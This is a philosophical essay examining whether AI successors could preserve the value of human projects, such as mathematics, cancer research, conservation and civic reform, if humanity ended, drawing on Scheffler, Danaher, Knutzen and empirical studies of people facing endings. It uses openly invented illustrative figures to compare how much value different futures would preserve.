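Kang and colleagues explain the fall by suggesting that players usually level up for the sake of what comes later and don't much enjoy the process. This is a reasonable guess, but the logs record only what players did, not how much they enjoyed it. If the guess is right, the fall is good evidence for the contrast between progress toward goals and activities that people enjoy now.

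Two details also fit the contrast badly. Making items, which looks like work toward a goal, became more common on the last day, perhaps because players no longer minded the risk of failing. Founding an expedition, the game's version of a guild, became less common, although it is sociable. Unlike a party, which is fun the same evening, a guild takes time to become worth having. So players may have cared about whether an activity would be worthwhile before the server closed, regardless of whether it had an end point. That would support local dependence, since the activities that declined were the ones that needed more time.

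The researchers also found that levelling fell on the last day of players who had quit earlier, while the game world was still going on. This makes it hard to attribute the fall to the world's ending. A player who is leaving has no further use for a stronger character, whatever happens to everyone else. The end of the trial stopped every player's game at the same time, whereas in Scheffler's scenarios you live out your normal lifespan and only later generations are missing. A closer parallel to the infertility scenario would be a game that closed to newcomers but let existing players carry on for years.

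Players showed little sign of the violence in James's novel. In *ArcheAge*, killing a character of your own race counts as murder and carries penalties. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in roughly the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. The words players used in group chats did not become less happy. Killing other players was among the ten actions most likely to rise on the last day of those who quit early, but ranked only 48th for those who stayed.

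The difference between players who left early and those who stayed doesn't show that people behave better when they face an ending together. The early leavers had probably lost interest in the game, while those who stayed probably liked it, so the two groups may have differed all along. The players also had much less to lose than people do in real life. Nobody died when XLGames deleted the characters, the players could look forward to the finished game, and they could still write to any friends they had made. We can therefore learn little from a player who gives up levelling for an evening about whether a biologist would give up her research for forty years.

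### People who believed in a date

Some people sincerely expect the world to end. Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, announced that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011, when God would take the saved to heaven. Everyone else would suffer on earth for five months before God destroyed it. Anyone who believed this should have expected money to be useless after May 21.

In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to test whether Camping's followers meant what they said. In the two weeks before the date, they offered people a choice between $5 now and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. They analysed answers from 23 followers and 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when. The typical Adventist would wait for $7. All but one of the followers preferred $5 now to any later sum on offer.

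The followers had therefore stopped caring about money that would arrive too late to use, but the vast majority said they had spent significant time "spreading the word". Warning people is a project with a goal and a deadline, and it needs only people who are already alive. Their effort is roughly what a defender of local dependence would predict, and it suggests that people can work hard in what they believe are the last weeks of the world.

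But these people expected heaven, or at least hoped for it, so they are not the people Scheffler has in mind. They also thought their warnings might affect someone's eternal fate. The sample was tiny, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part.

Some evidence suggests that belief in a soul changes how people take such news. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues report in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article forecasting humanity's end. In three further studies, though, soul believers resisted scientific evidence for such an end more strongly after thinking about symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's works, family or group. These results concern whether people accept a prediction and don't show whether those who accepted it would have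 gone on with their work. The first result does, however, support Scheffler's decision to set religious believers aside.

A vaguer expectation of the end is much more common than Camping's. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of the 1,409 people in their American national sample said they believed the world would end in their lifetime. If that belief were enough to make people lose interest in their activities, many Americans would already have lost it. Most of them presumably still save for retirement, which Camping's followers would have thought absurd. But agreeing with a statement in a survey may take much less conviction than turning down $500.

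People who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it also supported more extreme action against global threats, but those who thought God controlled it were less likely to support prevention. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that the researchers therefore reject the idea that anyone who expects the end will give up on the future. But people who support action against climate change usually think it might work. In the infertility scenario it is too late to prevent anything, so their support for action now is a poor guide to how they would feel then.

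Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to tackle climate change and to have children, though this is his comment and not a survey result. But he also told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. That would be some comfort to people in the succession scenario who expected AI heirs to build a good world, but not to the last generation in James's novel.

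### How bad people judge extinction to be

Asking people what they think of extinction is easier than watching them face it, and the samples are much larger. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Someone who chooses the second thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because only the second step takes away humanity's future.

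In another version, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people of the long-term consequences, and a fourth said the survivors' descendants would eventually enjoy a future without war or sadness. The 1,251 participants in Britain and 855 in the United States each answered only one version.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
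|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertility scenario. As long as 20 per cent of people can still have children, there will be later generations to read novels and finish research. If Scheffler is right, most people should therefore find the second step, which leaves nobody able to have children, much worse than the first. In Britain, clearly more people judged the second step worse than in the version with killing. In the United States, the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Most people in both countries still thought the first step was worse.

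This is some evidence against the idea that the loss of future generations is what horrifies nearly everyone most about extinction. But it is not strong evidence, because making 80 per cent of the world sterile would already deprive billions of people of children they might have wanted. The effect of the reminder also suggests that many people had not thought about the long term before they were reminded of it. Scheffler could say that this is just what he means by saying we take humanity's future for granted. A critic could just as reasonably say that people don't think about it because they don't rely on it. The researchers did not combine sterility with the reminder, which would have been a fairer test of Scheffler's intuition.

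Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked simply whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Across samples of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 people in China, between 66 and 70 per cent said bad and between 21 and 27 per cent said neither. That second group is larger than Scheffler's prediction that few people would be indifferent to the asteroid would suggest, although they may have meant that extinction would be neutral for the universe, not that they would be indifferent to it themselves.

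On average, the larger American sample ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public issues, below law and order and above transport. The median American in the smaller sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, so people may have ranked it low because other problems seemed more pressing. The ranking doesn't show how they would feel if they thought the chance was 100 per cent.

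These answers don't show whether anyone would lose motivation. A woman who judges extinction to be the worst thing that could happen might still look forward to her string quartet on Thursday, and a man who called it neither good nor bad on a questionnaire might see no point in getting up once he faced it. The surveys didn't ask which activities people would keep up, so they provide no direct evidence about the contrast between long-term goals and present enjoyment.

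### Opinions about AI successors

The surveys give a few hints about AI heirs. Participants in the research by Coleman and colleagues most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking extinction bad: the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. AI heirs who kept our science and literature in use might prevent much of the first loss, and the succession scenario already leaves out the violent deaths. But AI heirs could not fulfil a duty to protect future human beings if there were none. In the version with the wonderful future, Schubert and colleagues told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how many would have judged it so harshly if they had survived.

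Many people dislike the idea of creating the kind of AI that could be an heir. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2023, 69 per cent of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans. But the respondents expected humanity to continue, and such AI might seem to them a threat to that future. Someone who supports both bans could still prefer AI heirs to nobody if no more children were going to be born. To find out, researchers could describe the infertility scenario to one group and the succession scenario to another, and ask both groups which of their present activities they would continue.

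## What long-term projects need from the future, and whether AI heirs could provide it

Danaher thinks AI heirs could matter to us as much as human descendants do, if they were enough like us. He even suggests they could do more to keep our lives meaningful, because they would be less likely to die out.

### Danaher's case for artificial offspring

Danaher begins with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which Data, an android who longs to be more human, builds himself a daughter called Lal. The writers want viewers to sympathise with Data's wish to be like us. Danaher thinks we should wish to be more like Data, and build artificial offspring of our own. He argues as follows:

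1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives now.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife that keeps our lives meaningful.
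5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

He claims only that we have *a* reason, which other considerations could outweigh, and he doesn't want people to stop having children. The reason is that the lives of people alive now would gain meaning, and it doesn't depend on how good the offspring's own lives would be.

Danaher takes the first premise from Scheffler, and he admits that readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions to the asteroid and infertility scenarios are unlikely to be persuaded by the rest of his argument. He spends most of his own effort on the fourth premise, which claims that artificial offspring could make up a collective afterlife and that they could make up a better one than human children could.

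Danaher relies on the infertility scenario for the first of these claims. People in it would despair even though most of the missing children would have been unrelated to them, so they can't be worrying only about their own genes. Danaher concludes that they miss beings who live roughly as we do, with similar values and projects, and that such beings needn't belong to our species. But the scenario removes every kind of successor at once, so a woman's despair would look the same whether she missed human beings specifically or anyone who cares about science and music.

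Scheffler says in his footnote on nonhuman persons that if what matters is the survival of people who share our values and keep up our traditions, then nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well, and human beings without those values would be no help. He thinks most of us do hope our successors will share our values, but that we also want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. If he is right, similar values would not be enough to make AI heirs as good as human descendants.

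Danaher argues that artificial offspring might be better than human children because humans are fragile. We need air, water and a mild climate, and we don't live long enough to travel between stars. Artificial offspring could leave the earth before the sun destroys it and carry on our science and art elsewhere. Danaher isn't certain that lasting longer makes a collective afterlife better, but he thinks the chance is high enough that we should try to create artificial offspring as well, since he sees no apparent downside.

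But later in the same article he discusses the danger that robots cleverer than humans might threaten our existence, which would be a serious drawback. That objection has less force in the succession scenario, where humanity is ending anyway. Even then, few projects would gain much from the extra time. A ten-year drug trial gains nothing from somebody being alive after the sun has died. Altshuler imagines an immortal who records the extinction of every star and who would need successors that durable, but hardly anyone has a project like that.

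Danaher needs artificial offspring to be like us as well as tough. He wants their abilities to be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because drastically different beings might no longer care about our projects. Star Trek's Data would qualify only with his emotion chip installed, since a being without emotions might not share our values. An anonymous reviewer objected that our values may come partly from having bodies that fall ill and get hungry. Danaher replies that wanting knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't seem to require a biological body. His reply is easy to accept for number theory but harder for a novel about growing old, although people who have never been to war still enjoy the *Iliad*.

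Danaher takes a similarly practical view of consciousness. We can't directly observe that other people are conscious, so we infer it from their behavior and from what we know of ourselves. If artificial offspring behaved as we do, he thinks we should infer that they were conscious too, and worry about it no more than we worry that our grandchildren will be philosophical zombies, beings who act exactly like us but feel nothing.

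Behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in AI heirs than in our grandchildren, so people in the succession scenario could reasonably be less sure that their heirs would be conscious. Our grandchildren will have brains like ours, which grew in the same way, and nobody will have designed them to seem conscious. Engineers who set out to build heirs that resembled us would be trying to produce the same behaviour that we would take as evidence of consciousness. In P. D. James's novel, as Scheffler recalls, people lavish attention on dolls because there are no more babies, and a doll can be made to look more like a baby without coming any closer to having feelings. Whether this doubt should discourage people in the succession scenario depends on what they want their heirs to do.

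### A test with three futures

Danaher tests his view by changing Scheffler's doomsday scenario. In his version, the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings with hopes and values much like ours, and a meteor or a global computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. Danaher expects you would despair about as much as in the original scenario, and he infers that we can be as invested in a collective afterlife of artificial beings as in a human one.

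You might well be horrified, but that could simply be concern for them. If you learned that a virus would kill every elephant thirty days after your death, you would be upset for the elephants' sake, but that wouldn't mean you had been relying on elephants to give your work a point. Scheffler used the infertility scenario to remove this kind of grief, but Danaher brings it back.

The test also assumes that no humans will be born, which leaves the artificial beings as the only successors. Losing them would therefore be a disaster even if they were a poor substitute for descendants. Similarly, Hiller's traveller in the desert would be equally desperate to keep her last oranges whether or not she had preferred the apples.

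A better test would leave the AI heirs alive and ask what difference they make to particular activities. It would compare a normal human future, the infertility scenario and the succession scenario. Nobody dies early in any of them, and the last people are well looked after, so the only thing that changes is who comes next. For each activity, you ask how worthwhile it would be in each future. Then you can work out how much of the loss the heirs would restore:

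share restored = (value with AI heirs − value with no successors) ÷ (value with a human future − value with no successors)

The numbers below are invented, and show only how the comparison works.

| Activity | Human future | No successors | AI heirs | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a mathematical theory | 90 | 50 | 80 | 75% |
| Research on a distant cancer cure | 90 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
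| Playing in an amateur quartet | 80 | 80 | 80 | No loss to restore |

The quartet shows why the comparison needs all three futures. Someone who considered only the succession scenario would find the quartet flourishing and might credit the AI heirs, although it would have done just as well without them. Someone who thinks the quartet depends on a human future would put a lower number in the middle column and could then ask whether AI heirs would raise it.

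Scheffler comes close to this test when he asks whether the arrival of a new species of nonhuman persons would restore our confidence in the value of our activities. But he asks about our activities as a whole, and the answer could easily be yes for the mathematician's work and no for the cancer researcher's.

People's answers would still mix their feelings with their judgments about what is worth doing. Someone mourning humanity, as Metz would expect, might give everything a low score in the succession scenario, even activities that don't depend on the future, such as eating dinner. Researchers could ask separately how sad people would be and which activities they would still have reason to continue. They could also describe a fourth future, in which the AI heirs live on a distant planet and never learn anything about us. If people said these heirs restored the value of their work just as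 well, they would probably be taking comfort in the heirs' mere existence, since heirs who had never heard of the work could do nothing for it.

### Who finishes the mathematics

Long-term projects can need future people for at least three purposes: to finish the work, to benefit from it, or to take part in it. Most need them for more than one of these.

A mathematical theory mainly needs someone to finish it. Suppose a mathematician has spent twenty years on a theory that she expects to take another century. In the infertility scenario, her students would be the last mathematicians, and the theory would probably stay incomplete. In the succession scenario, AI heirs could continue it. They would not have to be especially advanced, because AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether a proof is correct also doesn't depend on who finds it, so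 her theory would be just as true if the heirs weren't conscious.

Whether the AI systems understand the proofs may matter to her, though. If she only wants the theorems proved, a machine that understands nothing could satisfy her. If she wants somebody to understand why they are true, and to feel some of the pleasure she felt when she saw how two parts fitted together, she needs heirs with minds. If she wants human beings to understand them, the AI systems need to finish the proofs while there are still people to read them.

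But AI systems good enough to finish her theory after her death would probably be good enough to finish it next year. She could then learn how it turns out, which many mathematicians would love, but she would have nothing left to contribute. Danaher wants to keep artificial offspring close to human ability for a different reason, but doing so would also help her keep contributing. However, heirs only as clever as we are might not finish the theory, so she may have to choose between learning the answer and helping to find it.

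### Humanity's unfinished work

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, explains why it might matter that somebody carries on work like hers. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes long, unfinished endeavours. Knutzen thinks science is one of these. Its goal is a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation starts where the last one stopped.

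Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's view, which emphasises preserving what we already value. If preservation were all that mattered, later generations might as well repeat our culture for ever. Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of getting closer to a goal, which he calls progress-value. He thinks art has only the first kind because it has no clear goal, and he mentions Picasso's reported remark, after visiting the Lascaux cave, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

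Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they win if their team does. A mathematician in the last generation could therefore share in a success that comes long after her death, if somebody continues her work. He also warns against caring too much about one's own contribution, which he finds "strangely narcissistic" in someone thinking about the future of humanity. People who never worked in science can still be glad that it will continue.

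He describes the runners who carry the baton as future human beings, but his account of why progress is valuable doesn't seem to require that they be human. Understanding how the universe began would be a great achievement for AI heirs too, and if they started from our physics, it would be natural to say that they had completed our work.

But not every AI heir could provide what these projects need. Knutzen imagines people standing in a long chain and holding lights, which form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody is watching. He agrees that the exercise is pointless if the people in the chain get nothing out of it either. He thinks science is different because it serves real values and people find meaning in taking part, and he suggests that a collective process may need enough of its participants to find it meaningful. Machines that produced huge numbers of correct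 theorems but had no interest in any of them would be uncomfortably similar to the chain of lights.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that a collective future can be meaningful, as an individual life can, and asks what follows if meaning works the same way for both. On Susan Wolf's account, a person's life is meaningful only if they care about something worthwhile and are actively engaged in it. Masny uses this account to argue that Knutzen draws the boundaries too narrowly.

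- Creating art and improving people's lives count as well as science, and neither has an end point. Builders have been at work on the Sagrada Família in Barcelona for more than 140 years, and when they finish it people will still have reason to make art. Laws against slavery also take continual effort to uphold.
- Humanity need not have started a project already. Knutzen accepts that if we had never taken on any projects with goals, his argument would give no reason to regret our extinction. Masny replies that someone drifting through a meaningless life has reason to find something worthwhile to do, and that an idle humanity would too.
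- It doesn't matter in itself how many centuries the work takes. If billions of people completed science in fifty years, Masny thinks this would be about as meaningful as if the same effort were spread over five thousand.

The third point could mean that the last generation would lose less by having no successors, if AI systems helped them complete a large part of science within their lifetimes. The infertility scenario leaves roughly a century, which might be plenty of time for some projects.

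If Masny is right that new projects count as much as old ones, then AI heirs who dropped our mathematics and invented an art form we couldn't follow might still have a meaningful future. An impartial observer in the infertile world could be glad of that, but it would not help the woman with the unfinished theory, who wants a successor to read her papers. She has more reason to hope for heirs who take up what we left undone, which is the kind Knutzen's account favours.

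The two philosophers are mainly asking why extinction would be bad, which is a different question from whether a present activity keeps its value. The relay race analogy connects the two questions, but only for people whose work somebody will use. A chemist whose results turn out to be a dead end may have worked just as hard as the others, and it is not obvious whether she shares in their eventual success.

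### A cure with no patients

Cancer research needs someone to finish it and people to benefit from it. The AI systems that would become our heirs could finish it, and might find a cure while many patients were still alive. But those patients would benefit just as much if the systems shut down on the day the last human died, so the prospect of a cure gives us no reason to want AI systems to outlive us.

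A cure for human cancer would help nobody once the last human had died. Danaher's artificial offspring would especially disappoint a cancer researcher, because he wants them to be free of human diseases and they wouldn't need her cure. Danaher himself says that finding a cure would mean less if nobody needed it after he had died. His artificial offspring might admire the researcher's papers, but she didn't go into medicine for admiration.

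It is less clear how to describe what has happened to her aim. She can't have wanted merely that nobody die of cancer, since an asteroid that killed everyone would then achieve what she wanted.

Her aim has failed for the patients who lived, since they went on dying without a cure until the end. A man who dies of cancer in the fortieth year of the infertility scenario is someone she wanted to save and didn't. But it seems wrong to say her aim has failed for the patients of the following century, because there won't be any for her to fail.

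For that later period, the aim seems best described as lapsed. Suppose you promise to feed your neighbour's cat whenever he goes away. If the cat dies in March and he goes away in July, you neither keep nor break your promise. This fits Rulli's view that the usefulness of such research gives us no reason to want more patients. Knutzen takes a similar view of hunger. Making sure that nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but he thinks only the probe might give us a reason to keep humanity going, because it could tell us whether there is intelligent life elsewhere.

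If the aim has lapsed, the researcher does not need AI heirs to save her from failure, because she has not failed. But she still loses part of what made her work worth doing, which was the prospect of helping a great many people. AI successors could not restore that prospect, because they are never ill.

AI heirs might be able to carry on her project if she described her aim more broadly. If she wants to understand how cells go wrong, they could complete the biology and find it fascinating. If she wants to relieve suffering, they could use her results to treat cancer in dogs for as long as dogs exist. Anyone who wants to protect later beings from harm could also help Danaher's artificial offspring, who would remain vulnerable to accidents, violence and power failures.

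Almost any project will survive if we describe it vaguely enough, so we should ask whether she would have accepted the broader aim before she heard about infertility. If she would have refused a foundation's offer to move her from leukaemia in children to tumours in dogs, then she was not working to relieve suffering in general.

### Rhinos and the neighbours they would get

Saving the rhino mainly benefits rhinos, so the project needs very little from later people. In the infertility scenario, a conservationist would have what Altshuler calls a clear end in sight, and once the last poacher had died, the rhinos could survive much as they did before humans arrived.

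AI heirs would remove that end point. They might want the savannah for solar panels or data centres, and then she would have to worry about them as well as the poachers. If she ran the three-way test, she might well find the succession scenario worse for her project than having no successors. The share restored would then be negative if a human future were better for the rhinos than an empty one, and the formula would make no sense if it were worse.

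AI heirs could also be a great help. Rhinos still suffer from droughts and disease when nobody is hunting them, and AI systems could keep waterholes full and move animals between small populations to prevent inbreeding. This work requires reliable behaviour but not consciousness or a shared history, and a modest network of pumps and cameras could do much of it.

Danaher's condition that artificial offspring should share our values is not very reassuring to a conservationist, since rhinos need protection from humans. She would want heirs who share her own values, which most people have never put into practice.

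### Reforming a city

A person who wants to reform her city needs others to take part. Suppose a councillor has spent years trying to create neighbourhood assemblies, in which residents decide how to spend part of the budget. The assemblies could do a lot of good for current residents, and they might be even more useful in the infertility scenario, because residents would have to decide which schools to close and which streets to abandon. But she also hoped to leave the city with a habit of self-government that would outlast her.

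Her hope requires residents who have interests of their own, disagree about them and accept a fair vote when they lose. Machines that kept the trams running in an empty city would not help fulfil it, but AI heirs might be residents of this kind. It would be natural to say that they had kept the assemblies going if they had lived in the city for decades with the last humans, sat in the assemblies and learned from older members how to run a meeting. This would be a much less natural description if they moved in after the last human had died and adopted a similar system because it was efficient.

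AI heirs might preserve some parts of the reformer's programme and make others irrelevant. Heirs who came into existence as adults would not need her nursery schools, and heirs who never fell ill would not need her clinics. They would still need fair courts and some way of sharing out electricity.

Scheffler doubts that we could feel at home in a future that belonged to nonhuman persons. But he imagines a species that appears suddenly, whereas the councillor would have attended meetings with the AI heirs for thirty years. She might feel more at home among them than among human descendants in 2500, whose language she could barely understand.

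Whether she would be right to call the AI heirs fellow citizens depends on what they are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks why the "us" in warnings that AI could kill "us all" could not include AI systems as well. Danaher thinks that a being's moral status should depend on what it is like now, not on how it came into existence. He notes that some people fear humans would treat artificial offspring as servants, or that the offspring would consider themselves superior. Either attitude would ruin the councillor's assemblies, though it would not stop the AI systems from proving theorems.

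### Who has to come after us

Blumenthal-Barby asked how different from humanity our successors could be and still console us. She observes that Scheffler does not think caregiver robots would be enough. The projects above suggest that the answer varies from one project to another.

Knowing about us is different from sharing our values. Historians of ancient Rome know a great deal about gladiatorial games without wanting to bring them back. AI heirs might likewise study our symphonies and remember them perfectly without wanting to hear one. Heirs could also share our values without knowing about us, if they started from nothing and came to love music very like ours.

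A composer who hopes that people will play her symphony in two hundred years needs both conditions, because someone has to find the score and someone has to care how it sounds. The mathematician's theory needs heirs who are interested in mathematics, but if they proved everything from scratch without opening her papers, her own work would have made no difference. The rhinos need neither condition, as long as whoever comes next leaves them alone or looks after them.

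A few projects need human successors, whatever AI heirs are like. A woman who wants to continue her family's line, or wants her people to survive as a people, may regard AI heirs as pleasant but not as her family or her people. Danaher would say that similar lives are what count. That may be a good reason for her to care less about ancestry, but it doesn't show that AI heirs would give her what she wants.

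People would also need good reason to believe that AI heirs would carry on their projects. Danaher says we needn't see artificial offspring before we die, as long as humanity is committed to creating them and will probably succeed. In the succession scenario, the last people would meet their heirs but never see how they behaved with no humans around. The composer might hear an AI orchestra play her symphony every week and still wonder whether it would keep playing after the last person in the audience had died. Parents can't check on their grandchildren after their own deaths either, but they have seen many earlier generations grow up and go on playing music.

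Even heirs who began by sharing our values might not keep them. Danaher wants artificial offspring to be similar to us and to last for an extremely long time, but the longer they last, the less likely they are to stay similar. Human tastes have changed enormously in five hundred years, and AI heirs might last five million. Their designers could try to prevent this by making some values impossible to change. That might guarantee the composer an audience, but it might not help the mathematician, because heirs who could never become interested in anything new would probably be bad at mathematics.

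## Two conclusions about AI heirs: they supply most of what depends on the future, or little depends on it

Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, try to comfort the composer in the succession scenario. Anna says AI heirs will keep playing the composer's symphony. Ben says most of the value of composing never depended on later listeners. Both could be right, because Anna's claim is about what AI heirs can do, and Ben's is about how much the composer needs from anyone who comes later.

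### Two arguments

If we extend Anna's thought to activities in general, we get this argument:

1. Some of the value of our present activities depends on somebody coming after us.
2. Most of these activities need somebody who will finish the work, use it or enjoy it.
3. AI heirs could do most of that.
4. So AI heirs could supply most of the value that depends on the future.

Ben's thought, which draws on Frankfurt and Wolf, becomes this one:

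1. An activity loses value in the infertility scenario only to the extent that it needs something in particular from later people.
2. Most of what makes our activities worthwhile, such as enjoyment, friendship and help for the living, needs nothing from later people.
3. So only a little of the value of our present activities depends on the future.

Anna's third premise is true of an unfinished mathematical theory and probably of a symphony, but not of research on a distant cancer cure, because AI heirs could complete the research but would never need the cure. Ben's first premise rules out background dependence, so anyone who believes in background dependence will reject his argument at the start.

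Both conclusions can be true of the same person. A retired bus driver might spend most of his time on his allotment and in a choir, and a little on a history of the town's bus routes that he hopes somebody will continue. Little of what he does depends on the future, and AI heirs could supply most of what does. Neither conclusion is true of a researcher who has given up nearly everything else for a cure she expects in 2150. Only Anna is right about a mathematician who lives for her unfinished theory, and only Ben is right about a cellist whose one stake in the future is a mild hope that her family line will continue.

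### How much AI heirs would add

Let the value of everything people now do be 1, on the assumption that humanity has a long future. Let *d* be the share of that value that depends on the future, and *s* the share of *d* that AI heirs could supply. If nobody comes after us, people keep 1 − *d*. AI heirs give back *ds*, so with them people keep:

1 − *d* + *ds* = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*)

The table gives the value people keep for some invented figures.

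| | No successors | AI heirs supply 10% of *d* | AI heirs supply 80% of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much depends on the future (*d* = 0.7) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Little depends on the future (*d* = 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Anna is right throughout the last column and Ben throughout the bottom row, so both are right in the bottom right-hand corner. If AI heirs supply 80 per cent of what depends on the future, they add 0.56 when *d* is 0.7 but only 0.16 when *d* is 0.2. It therefore matters less whether Anna is right if little depends on the future, as Ben thinks.

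### Why *s* may fall when *d* does

In the table, *s* stays the same when *d* changes, but in practice it would probably change too, because AI heirs are better at supplying some things than others. For people's activities as a whole, *s* is an average of the shares that AI heirs could restore to each activity, weighted by how much of that activity's value depends on the future. If a critic shows that an activity never depended on the future, that activity drops out of the average.

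The figures in this example are illustrative, and neither Scheffler nor Frankfurt gives any. Suppose our activities are worth 100 units, and Scheffler counts 70 of them as dependent on the future. Art and knowledge account for 40 of the 70, and AI heirs could supply 80 per cent of those. Projects for human benefit account for the other 30, and AI heirs could supply 10 per cent of those. Now suppose Frankfurt is right that people value playing and understanding for their own sake, and that 30 of the 40 units from art and knowledge therefore never depended on the future.

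| | Dependent, for Scheffler | AI heirs supply | Dependent, if Frankfurt is right | AI heirs supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and knowledge | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Projects for human benefit | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 35 | 40 | 11 |

On Scheffler's count, *s* is 35/70, or 50 per cent. If Frankfurt is right, it is 11/40, or about 28 per cent, because his objection removes the value that AI heirs were best at supplying and leaves the cancer research. Someone who accepted Frankfurt's objection but kept the 50 per cent from Scheffler's list might credit the heirs with 20 of the 40 units, when they would supply only 11.

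With AI heirs, people would keep 65 units on Scheffler's count and 71 if Frankfurt is right. These totals are close, but the heirs supply 35 of the 65 units and only 11 of the 71. So two people could agree that the succession scenario would be fairly tolerable but disagree about whether the AI heirs made it so.

The share *s* can also rise as *d* falls. Timmerman argues that most people already work mainly for the living. Suppose we accept on this basis that 20 of the 30 units of human benefit don't depend on the future, and leave art and knowledge as Scheffler had them. The dependent value is then 50 units, of which AI heirs supply 33, so *s* is 66 per cent. The critics can make AI heirs look better or worse at replacing what is lost, depending on which activities they argue don't depend on the future.

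Once Frankfurt's objection has removed most of the units for art, 80 per cent may be too high for the rest. The ten units that remain might consist largely of the hope that *human beings* will go on playing the music, which AI heirs can't fulfil. Adding the units may also be a mistake, since Hiller's example of a traveller in the desert shows that the value of two goods together need not equal the sum of their separate values. A scientist might bear losing either her research or her music, but not both. The sums are useful mainly for showing that we have to estimate *s* again whenever the list of activities changes.

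### When the sums stop working

If Scheffler is right about background dependence, even the 30 units that seemed safe on his count are at risk, including the amateur quartet's evenings.

We could represent this with a factor *b*, the share of their value that activities in general keep when their background changes. People then keep *b* × [1 − *d*(1 − *s*)]. If AI heirs count as carrying on human history, *b* might stay at 1, and people keep 65 units on Scheffler's count. If they don't count, and *b* falls to 0.2, people keep 13. Better heirs could raise this only to 20 units, even if they finished every theorem and played every symphony.

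So for a believer in background dependence, listing what AI heirs could do for each activity misses the main question, which is whether they would be further links in the chain of generations. (For someone who thinks that a solitary dinner keeps its full value in the infertility scenario, *b* is 1 whatever happens, and the earlier sums are adequate.)

### Whether AI heirs could be some of us

One way to approach the question is to ask what we are. Sauchelli notes that people who warn that AI could cause our extinction seldom say whom they mean by "us", and that some use the term broadly. He quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, who includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to.

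Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. Animalists think that each of us is a biological organism. If they are right, a digital AI could not be one of us, even if it understood Haydn's music well. Supporters of the psychological approach think that each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as things like its memories, plans and character are continuous enough. Some of them think that a mind like ours needs a living brain. Others think that a mind depends on how its states work and connect, whatever they are made of, so they could accept an AI with the right kind of mental life as one of us.

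Neither theory fits everything people tend to say about extinction. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists rightly class them as a new species, although they still speak our languages and enjoy our books. He suspects many people would deny that we had gone extinct. An animalist can agree by broadening the theory to include species that descend from ours in the right way. But in another case he imagines, people survive a ruined environment by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Even a broadened animalism would count that as our extinction, and he thinks many people who worry about existential risk would not.

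Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory, but he doubts that present AI systems could be part of humanity, because he is not yet convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in a digital form. He adds that AIs could still deserve moral consideration without being part of humanity, as many animals do.

His question is close to Scheffler's, but an answer to one doesn't settle the other. If minds just like ours evolved on Mars after the last human died, and never found out that we had existed, they might be the same kind of thing as us on the psychological approach, but they would not be continuing our history. The monks of an old monastery are not descended from one another, but they form an unbroken line because each generation admits and teaches the next. This shows that a chain can continue without ancestry, but not that it can continue without humanity, since all the monks have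 been human.

AI heirs would raise this problem because they could inherit our way of life but not our genes, whereas human children normally inherit both. *Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, offers a comparison that counts against AI heirs. It contrasts our evolution from earlier apes with an imaginary history in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. They might run it admirably, but it would be odd for the last chimps to think of them as family.

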